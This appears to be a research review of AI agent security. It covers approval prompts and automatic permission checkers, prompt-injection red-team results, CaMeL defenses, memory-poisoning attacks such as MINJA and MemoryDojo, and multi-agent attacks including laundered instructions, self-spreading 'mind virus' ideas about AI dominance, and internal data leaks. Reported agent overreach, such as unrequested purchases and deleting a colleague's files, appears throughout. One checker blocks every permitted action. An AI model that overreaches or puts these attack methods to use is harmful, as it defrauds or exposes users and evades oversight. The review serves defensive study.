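People supervise agents better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, which included answering email and traveling to an airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them.

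One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had not already allowed, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, those helped by the model blocked 53.9 percent, and those who wrote their own rules blocked about 40 percent. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers were 20 percentage points behind the first group. Their gap from the second group was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers blocked less because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the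 day, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements.

It is hard to say exactly why people refused 60 percent of the bad actions in one of Yan's groups and 14 percent in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount or the recipient, and participants saw at most 18 of them. Supervising was their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish coding work. Refusing a lounge pass also takes less expertise than spotting a destructive command. The comparison still casts doubt on the idea that people are generally bad at reviewing actions, and it suggests that companies should look at what their prompts display.

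*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

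Displaying more information may not help. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviewing it because of fatigue, overload or lack of time. Some products try to reduce the number of prompts by learning from a user's past decisions. If the user approved many requests while tired and trying to meet a deadline, the product learns to approve the kinds of requests the user did not read.

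### Actions that nobody ruled out

Dangerous commands are easier to recognize than commands that exceed someone's authority. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents had to cancel jobs, restart services and delete old files or code branches. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of ticket numbers but does not say whose files. The agent proposes deleting some that belong to a colleague, and the checker approves.

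Claude Code's checker wrongly approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54 percent), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80 percent), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 percent). The checkers also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of the actions within the user's authority. Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, but the samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance. There was no good evidence that any of the three checkers could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones on these tasks.

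Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 forbidden actions, compared with 10 for the default model, but on a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 returned no verdict whenever a case reached the second, more careful stage of checking. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so it blocked every case that reached that stage, whether the action was forbidden or permitted.

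The main difficulty was missing information. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which area, owner and project the agent could touch. The checkers' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

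These results show how well a checker can perform when given a complete rule. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, while a manager has to think of the rule before anything goes wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that a company would gain more from stating the limits of a task once than from approving its steps one by one.

A company that uses software to enforce least privilege for agents must accept either some failed tasks or some excess access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that remove the permissions a task does not seem to need. One based on RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, removed at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11 percent but left agents with more unnecessary access.

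### Attacks on the automatic checker

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how permission modes affect prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts against each combination of model and mode. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

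| Agent and model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had very few to prevent. The table therefore shows less about Claude Code's checker than Anthropic's headline suggests. A checker's effect is clearer in Codex, where automatic review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42.

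A result of zero in 720 runs also does not rule out failures. By a common statistical rule, an event that never occurs in n independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/n, here about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test did not include an attacker who adapts to the defenses in use. The test also used the firm's own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of its review mode shortly before Anthropic published the results.

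Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which testers inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Later in August, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who specializes in prompt injection, had got malicious code past auto mode. Rehberger estimated that this worked in 80 percent of attempts. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked its command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys, which limits the damage even when the model and the classifier are both wrong.

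An attack can also be contained in the assignment itself. Many companies let a coding agent work on "issues", the bug reports and requests that people file about a piece of software. If strangers can file issues, they can in effect give the agent orders. Singh, Yang and Chen found in *IssueTrojanBench* that 66.5 percent of malicious issues got past every safeguard in Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, according to Vaughan (2026). A checker that compares an agent's actions with its assignment is of little use here, because the assignment is malicious.

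### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the data

Classifiers and training make prompt injection attacks less likely to succeed, while CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) restricts what a successful attack can change. Debenedetti et al. published the design in 2025, building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

In the invoice case, the first model would see the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the supplier's email. It would write a short program that fetches the email, has the second model extract the invoice details, looks up the purchase order and makes the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, would run the program. The second model would read the email but have no tools, so it could only fill in values such as an amount or an account number. A hidden instruction to forward the supplier list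 would have no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards anything.

A fraudster who cannot add a payment might still change the account number in one already planned. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it, then checks those labels against the company's policy before each tool call. The interpreter keeps an account number from an email out of the payment tool only if someone has written a policy requiring account numbers to come from the supplier database.

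*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits emails containing stolen data. CaMeL, by contrast, can allow a tool in one case and refuse it in another, depending on where the content came from.

The drawback is that the first model must plan without seeing the data. It needs to know in advance what each tool's output will look like, so a company has to document its tools more fully, and the model cannot easily change course after an unexpected result. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Putting each agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. That is still a large loss for a routine business process, but it may keep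 shrinking as models get better at planning.

They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to read a database of job applicants and a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. A hidden instruction in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent. The third agent treated this untrusted text as a trusted request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

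The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction and a separate set of data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The additional drop in completed tasks on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points on average and less than one point for the two strongest models. The tests show that attackers could not add steps to a plan. Because the tests used no policies on data, they do not rule out that attackers could corrupt a value within a plan.

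CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, when earlier steps have already taken effect. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A company could then require that every payment be matched to a purchase order beforehand and eventually be recorded afterward. A check on single calls cannot establish that the record will follow.

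### When the approver is the accountable person

The experiments give reasons for caution about holding people accountable for an action just because a log records their name and the time they approved it. In Yan's 133 approved cases of overreach, the assistant went beyond what the user had asked for, but a log would show every case as authorized by the user. The participants' own sense of control would not have revealed the problem either.

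How accountable an approver should be depends largely on what they could realistically have noticed. Suppose a clerk receives two payment requests a day, each stating the amount, the recipient and whether the account number has changed. If the clerk has time to check and can refuse without trouble, it is reasonable to expect the clerk to explain why a bad payment went through. This is much less reasonable if the clerk sees two hundred technical commands a day and must clear them to finish other work. In that case, the head of accounts, who decided what needs approval, and the provider, which designed the prompt, had more influence over the outcome than the clerk.

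Dziemian and colleagues' competition raises another problem. When a clerk approves a batch of work based on the agent's own summary, the approval shows only that the clerk read the summary. The agent may be compromised, and its summary may not disclose this.

With an automatic checker, no person approves each action. The closest a person comes to approving it is choosing the mode, and often nobody makes that choice deliberately. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this to every plan. Administrators can set a different default or turn the mode off. A company that leaves it on should therefore make someone accountable for that decision, as it would for a rule that allows small payments without a signature.

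Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that this will work only if the review is quite different from clicking through prompts. A company can repeat the experiment on its own approvers by occasionally showing them harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many they refuse. If they refuse only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard, and it will have trouble justifying a policy that puts the blame on them.

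## Experiments on persistent memory

Most tests of approval prompts and classifiers put the hostile text and the harmful action in the same session, but with persistent memory they can be weeks apart. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the invoice assistant's, in which an email plants a false user preference and the agent then sends a copy of every later invoice to an outsider.

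### From an email to a payment

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide an agent's long-term memory into three kinds:

- Factual memory holds saved notes, such as a supplier's billing dates.
- Experience memory holds past cases, which record what the agent did in an earlier task and how it turned out.
- Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, often in files that the agent can edit itself. Dash and colleagues consider it a higher-impact target because it directs what the agent does step by step.

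A planted note causes harm only after four steps: the agent writes it, the store keeps it, a later request retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Text from outsiders usually enters at the writing step. An agent may save something because the text it reads contains an instruction to do so, or because its standing instructions are to keep whatever seems useful. It may also condense a long session into a summary or write up a finished task as a procedure. In the last three cases, the model selects what to keep, so content from a hostile email can be saved even if the email contains no command to remember it.

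The delay occurs because many systems retrieve entries that resemble the new request, so a false account number can lie unused until the supplier's next invoice arrives. If several people share a memory, a false entry that one user plants can also change the answer a colleague receives. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a health-records agent used by doctors and nurses who share one memory so that each person's queries can help the others.

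### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

AgentPoison (2024) assumed an attacker who could edit the agent's memory directly, as *InjecMEM* (2026) points out in a comparison of attacks. Few outsiders have such access. The attacker planted past cases that the agent would retrieve when it encountered a chosen trigger. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes the attack's success as high even when the planted entries were a very small share of the memory.

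*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks a series of harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to save its own misleading reasoning in memory. According to Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, more than 95 percent of injections succeeded in the original tests, and on most datasets more than 70 percent of attacks produced the wrong result the attacker wanted.

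In most of the 2026 experiments, the attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the agent, not an account. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to office assistants. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 cases in which the text arrived from a user, a tool or another agent. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) had six current models run a simulated back office for 60 sessions. MemoryDojo takes its tasks from AgentDojo, adds hostile text to a single tool result, and follows the agent through later tasks.

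| Study | Agents and memory | Where the attacker's text arrives | Attacks that changed later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes, with notes and past cases; Hermes also writes procedures | Web pages, emails, files and tool results | About 5% on OpenClaw, 43% on Hermes |
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems with notes or past cases, four models | Emails and calendar invitations | About 60% |
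| Gao and colleagues | Three types of store, ten models | User messages, tool results, other agents' messages | 63% |
| Motwani | Notes on suppliers and contacts, six models | Outside documents | 2% to 93%, depending on the model |
| Yang and colleagues, *MemoryDojo* | Five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna | One tool result | 15% to 46% of runs, or 30% to 71% with wording tuned to the memory system |

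Each figure for OpenClaw and Hermes is the share of attacks that reached memory multiplied by the share of those that later influenced the agent. Both shares were higher for Hermes. It saves more freely and loads its saved memory into the opening instructions of every session, while OpenClaw looks at its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues tested both with the same model, so the difference comes from the software around the model.

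What an agent saves to memory also depends on the model. In Motwani's back office, Llama 4 Maverick saved something from all 108 distinct planted documents, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved something from only six. Caution at this stage can also keep out legitimate information when nobody is attacking. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents.

Saving a note does not guarantee that the agent will use it. In MemoryDojo, the memory system Graphiti stored 98 percent of the planted texts but retrieved them in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about relationships and can leave out the original passage. However, when an agent does act on a false note, it may save a record of its actions that repeats the false content. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems, so deleting the original note may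 not end the attack.

### Does a full memory protect the agent?

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues retested MINJA by trying to make the health-records agent return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate entries already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7 percent and zero. The researchers conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way. However, the rates rose to 38 and 27 percent when the agent retrieved ten entries per question instead of three.

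Karunanidhi tested a much fuller memory store and got nearly the opposite result. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, with about 250 exchanges stored for each question. Adding three false statements per question, about 1.2 percent of the store, cut accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. The assistants that Torres and colleagues attacked already held a simulated week of office mail, which did not protect them either.

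The results probably differ because the planted entries resembled the request more closely in some tests than in others. In the hospital test, the genuine entries about the patient matched the question more closely than the planted ones, which also named a second patient. The false statements in Karunanidhi's experiment reused the key words of the questions, and a false statement ranked first every time. A real attacker could often predict those key words. For example, anyone posing as a supplier can guess that the invoice assistant will look up that supplier's account number.

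MemoryDojo offers a more direct comparison because it ran the same tasks with and without about 50 earlier sessions of harmless conversation. Filling the memory with these sessions weakened the attack on all five memory systems and stopped it completely on one, Letta. On Memora, the most vulnerable, the planted text affected only 5 percent of later tasks, but 45 percent of runs had at least one affected task. The rate for whole runs matters more to a company that keeps an agent running for months, since one misdirected payment may cause a serious loss.

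### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were already trying to plant text in assistants' memories. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Most were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

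Microsoft counted attempts, so its finding shows that ordinary companies have the motive and the means to influence assistants' recommendations, but not how many recommendations they changed. Microsoft also noted that the effect varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviors no longer worked. A changed recommendation would be hard to spot. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers and commits millions to the one it recommends, having forgotten clicking a button weeks earlier.

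### Defenses and their costs

Karunanidhi tested a filter that screens text before an agent saves it to memory. The filter caught 83 percent of hidden instructions on a standard test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. A false statement, such as a wrong account number, contains no suspicious wording, so a filter that looks only at the text could detect the error only if it already had the correct number.

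Gao and colleagues had more success with a check on whether each new entry was consistent, which cut corrupted answers from 63 to 20 percent. Accuracy on clean tasks fell only slightly, from 94.4 to 93.7 percent. With the check in place, 5 percent of attacks still worked when a single entry carried the whole attack, 23 percent when the attacker split the content among several entries that each looked harmless, and 28 percent when an entry did harm only in a later situation, such as preparing a month-end report.

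Models can also misjudge which memory entries to trust. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model help score each candidate entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries and left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious.

**Filtering at retrieval.** Torres and colleagues applied a strict seven-point check when a note was saved and a second check whenever the agent retrieved one. Average attack success fell below 12 percent on three of their four models and to 20 percent on the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the memory system they examined most closely, answer quality usually fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in the test did not know about the defense and could not adapt to it.

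A simpler approach ranks entries partly by their source. In Karunanidhi's system, the relevant part of an entry's score is

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. A trusted entry wins only if the outside entry's lead in similarity is smaller than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the product's default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, that limit is 0.175. The false statements led by 0.32, so the defense had no measurable effect.

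Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the limit to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 30 to 47.5 percent. But when Karunanidhi removed the attacker and had the genuine answers come from outside sources, the same weights cut accuracy from 86 to 4 percent, because every entry that contained an answer was ranked far down the list. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that may come from outside, but has not tested this.

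Motwani compared source labels that the model could see with source labels that ordinary code enforced. Visible labels cut attack success to 0 or 1 percent on four models, but left it at 15 percent on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent on Llama 4 Maverick. When code enforced the labels, an agent could not act on an outsider's note until the user confirmed it, and no attack succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 5 percent of attacks succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, 15 percent succeeded. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, so a careless person could approve more bad requests than the simulated user did.

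With no attacker present, agents using every model completed 86 percent of requests correctly without involving the user under enforcement, down from between 89 and 100 percent without it. The agents needed 15 genuine facts from outside across 105 requests, and each fact required one question to the user or one confirmation. A company that deals with the same few suppliers every month would therefore face fewer questions and confirmations than one that constantly takes on new suppliers.

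Merging notes also caused a problem with the labels. When the memory system combined a user's statement with an outsider's note on the same subject, it labeled the result untrusted, and cautious models asked the user for the same detail again. Without enforcement, this lowered the three most cautious models to between 70 and 75 percent. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved the problem.

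Motwani's system deleted outsiders' notes after 20 sessions unless a user had confirmed them. This limits how long a planted note can stay in memory, but it also removes facts the company needs. With three of the models, no request was missing a needed detail before the defenses were added, but 1 to 4 percent were afterward.

**Separate memory stores for each user** keep an entry planted in one person's memory from reaching colleagues. They also prevent accidental disclosure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one case in which a pooled search returned another user's entries. However, with separate stores, users no longer benefit from one another's experience. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise that shares reusable experience but keeps personal preferences separate, and recommends consent and safeguards for real use. None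 of the experiments in the table compared shared with separate stores, so they don't measure how much users lose through separation. Separate stores also don't help when an email poisons the recipient's own memory.

### What a note's record should contain

If the invoice assistant pays a fraudster in April because of a note it saved in March, the clerk on duty may never have seen the note or the email behind it, and may not have worked there when the note was saved. Even a clerk who approved the payment had little chance of noticing the problem. More of the responsibility therefore falls on the head of accounts, who controls what the agent may save and who can share its memory, and on the provider, which sets the defaults. The contrast between OpenClaw and Hermes suggests how much those defaults can matter.

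To resolve this, the company needs to know where the invoice note came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent created each memory, through which channel, the agent's trust level at the time, and every later change. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also considers whether a memory conflicts with others and whether an agent later used it in an important decision. A useful record of the invoice note would identify the email and its sender, the session and user, each merge or rewrite, anyone who confirmed the account number, and every payment based on the note.

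The record should keep a note's original source even after someone confirms the note. In Motwani's system, a confirmed value becomes the user's own statement, so the system doesn't keep asking the user about it. If the record kept only this new status, it would list the clerk who confirmed the fraudster's account number as the source of that number.

Ordinary code should label each memory with its source, because a model may get the source wrong. The attack in *Is it my preference?* (2026) exploits memory systems that record other people's posts as the user's own preferences. A model that reviewed the posts classified them as benign in all five scenarios.

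Good records also make it possible to repair the damage from planted items. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried one. Between 67 and 93 percent of the planted items that the models had saved stayed in memory when their sources were not recorded, compared with none when they had source labels. Because the labels covered whole sessions, a withdrawal could also delete genuine facts from the same session, and Motwani did not measure how many. Deleting the note would not recover money already sent, so the company also needs the list of payments that relied on it.

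## Experiments on messages between agents

False text in a message reaches another agent at once, whereas a false note in an agent's memory can go unused for weeks until a matching task comes up. The receiving agent may also have permissions that the sender lacks.

### Four ways to connect agents

Companies connect agents in four common ways, and often mix them. A coordinator divides a job among workers and combines their results. In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it. Peers message one another directly. With shared storage, one agent writes a file that another reads later.

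| Arrangement | In the invoice case | What the receiver often cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and workers | A coordinator has one worker read the email and another make the payment | The paying worker: whether the order began with the clerk or the email. The coordinator: what the reading worker left out |
| Chain | One agent extracts the invoice, the next matches it to a purchase order, and a third pays | What the first agent read |
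| Peers | The invoice assistant messages the forecasting agent | Whether the assistant has the authority to make this request |
| Shared storage | Several agents update one supplier file | Who wrote an entry, and at whose request |

Worker agents usually carry out a coordinator's instructions without independently verifying them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The coordinator chooses its next step based on the workers' results and error messages.

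### The same command from three senders

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would run a harmful command delivered in three ways. Seventeen models ran it at least once when a user typed it, 15 when the agent found it hidden in a document, and all 18 when one agent found it in a document and passed it to a second agent that could run commands.

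Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust fellow agents more than they trust people, but their experiment gives only weak support for this. They counted a model as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. When the six versions of the attack are counted separately, the models ran the command in about 74 percent of cases when it came from the user, 58 percent when it came from the document and 81 percent when it came from the other agent. The user's message and the document also surrounded the command with pushy text, such as demands to act without confirmation, which could have alerted a model. The relaying agent sent only the command, and the agent that received it had standing instructions to expect requests from other agents.

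In a follow-up, agents based on three of the models had a tool meant only for testing network connections. They still ran the harmful command when it came from a user or a document. None ran it when another agent relayed it, because the second agent picked out the network address and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the relayed attack worked on all three models.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave agents the same false report, word for word, and changed only the route by which it arrived. The agents adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85 percent) when it arrived as the result of work they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 (46 percent) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

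Resisting one kind of falsehood also does not make a model resistant to another. Among 18 models, those that rarely gave in to a peer's unsupported claim tended to accept forged documents most often. A company that tests its agents only with hostile documents therefore learns little about how they respond to one another.

### Attacks through a coordinator

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked systems built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A user asked for help with a web page or file that contained hostile text made to look like an error report. A worker agent passed the false report to the coordinator, which responded by calling an agent that could run code. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as the output of a trusted worker.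 The attack is a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem in which the request passes through an additional agent.

A malicious web page caused these systems to run hostile code in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, averaged across models. For some combinations of model and coordinator, it succeeded in every attempt. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never did so on the same systems.

Those rates date from early 2025. Wang and Mannby tested newer models in unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex, using a forged record instead of a hostile command. They asked 180 questions about facts in a fictional archive, such as who designed a treaty. For each question, the archive held the genuine record and at least one forgery that contradicted it. Each forgery could be recognized by its date, which was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and by its lack of the catalog line that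 every genuine record had. The coordinator either searched the archive itself or had to delegate the search to a sub-agent.

| Product and forgery | Coordinator searches | Cheaper model works alone | Coordinator delegates to cheaper model | Coordinator delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
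| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

Each figure is the number of wrong answers out of 180. In Claude Code, the coordinator was Claude Opus 5 and the cheaper model was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Delegation did almost no harm when the sub-agent was as capable as the coordinator, so most of the damage came from using a weaker model to read the documents. The coordinator, Opus 5, also contributed, because it sometimes gave the wrong answer even when the report included a warning. With five forged documents, Haiku 4.5's report mentioned the suspicious origin in 96 of 180 cases, and Opus 5 still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96. When the report left the warning out, Opus 5 was wrong in 54 of 84 cases. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since the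 two models together made far fewer errors with the five forgeries than Haiku 4.5 did alone.

The effect also depends on the forgery containing warning signs that only a careful reader would catch. When Wang and Mannby removed both warning signs from another forgery, a false correction notice, Opus 5 got 175 of 180 answers wrong when working alone, and delegation made no difference. Explicit instructions to the agents failed in every arrangement tested. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with one search. An invoice assistant is more exposed, because a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account may be hard to check using only the company's files.

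The problem gets worse when agents pass reports along a chain. In a simulated test, an attacker misled a worker, which reported to a third agent that never saw the original record. Five models tested as the third agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, and none in another 780 when they received the original record along with a misled worker's report. An agent that has only the report can hardly do better, so these failures show how a lack of evidence can mislead even an agent with good judgment.

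### Spread from agent to agent

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) introduced an attack in which malicious instructions copy themselves from one agent to the next. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, the paper found that more powerful models carried out the attack more effectively and that labeling messages by source was not a sufficient defense by itself. An outside attacker doesn't need access to the company's internal channels, because the first compromised agent passes the instructions on in its ordinary messages.

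Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. An ideology of AI dominance over people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could message only one other agent, the idea rarely spread further.

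In a second setup, agents met in pairs and lost their working context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an infected agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the number of infected agents tends to grow once each meets more than 1/p others. For ideas containing a request to take a specific action, p was about 0.55 when the agent had saved the text in a file that its software loads into every session's instructions, so two meetings per agent would be enough for growth. When the text was in some other file, p fell to 0.17, and growth would take about six meetings per agent.

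Some ideas changed as they spread. A message about AI dominance turned into messages about keeping the computing environment in good order. An investigator who searches later messages for the original wording could therefore miss much of the spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues selected their messages through many rounds of automated improvement, so the infection rates are higher than accidental spread would produce. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded an infected one to delete the text. Agents with work to do also spread ideas less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. On a simulated social network, the same methods failed to produce a message that spread, and the researchers found no sign of very successful spread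 on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

### Private data in internal messages

Agents can also expose information to one another when nobody attacks them. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested five models, the newest from 2024, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. A typical scenario held 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them. A message counted as a leak if it contained any of the other fields.

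When two agents divided the work, 27.2 percent of final answers leaked private data, compared with 43.2 percent for a single agent. But 68.8 percent of runs leaked data in messages between the agents. In 41.7 percent of runs, the data leaked only through internal channels, so a company that checked only final answers would have missed it.

Hostile input made little difference. Internal messages leaked in 69.3 percent of runs with no attack and in 66.3 to 70.6 percent of runs with one. The leaks occurred because agents passed on more context than the receiving agents needed. Rates varied much more by model, from 28.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 percent for Mistral Large. A smaller set of tests on four popular frameworks, also without attacks, gave rates of 28 to 35 percent, so the main figure should not be used as an estimate for companies in general.

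These leaks breach data minimization, the rule that each party should receive only the data it needs. They give an attacker who controls one agent more data to steal, as in the earlier example of three agents with harmless permissions, but they do not mean that an outsider obtained anything.

In a separate test, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48 to 1 percent but left internal leaks at 31 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for internal messages and shared memory that removed fields the receiving agent did not need. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. Task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly in scenarios where the agents had a legitimate reason to share the data.

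### Agents that check other agents

A second agent can also stop a mistake or a bad request. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, put 19 current models into small teams with a scripted teammate. In some tests the teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut, and in others it falsified or hid a result. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93 percent of the tests of each kind. The older models in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment did much worse, although the requests were different.

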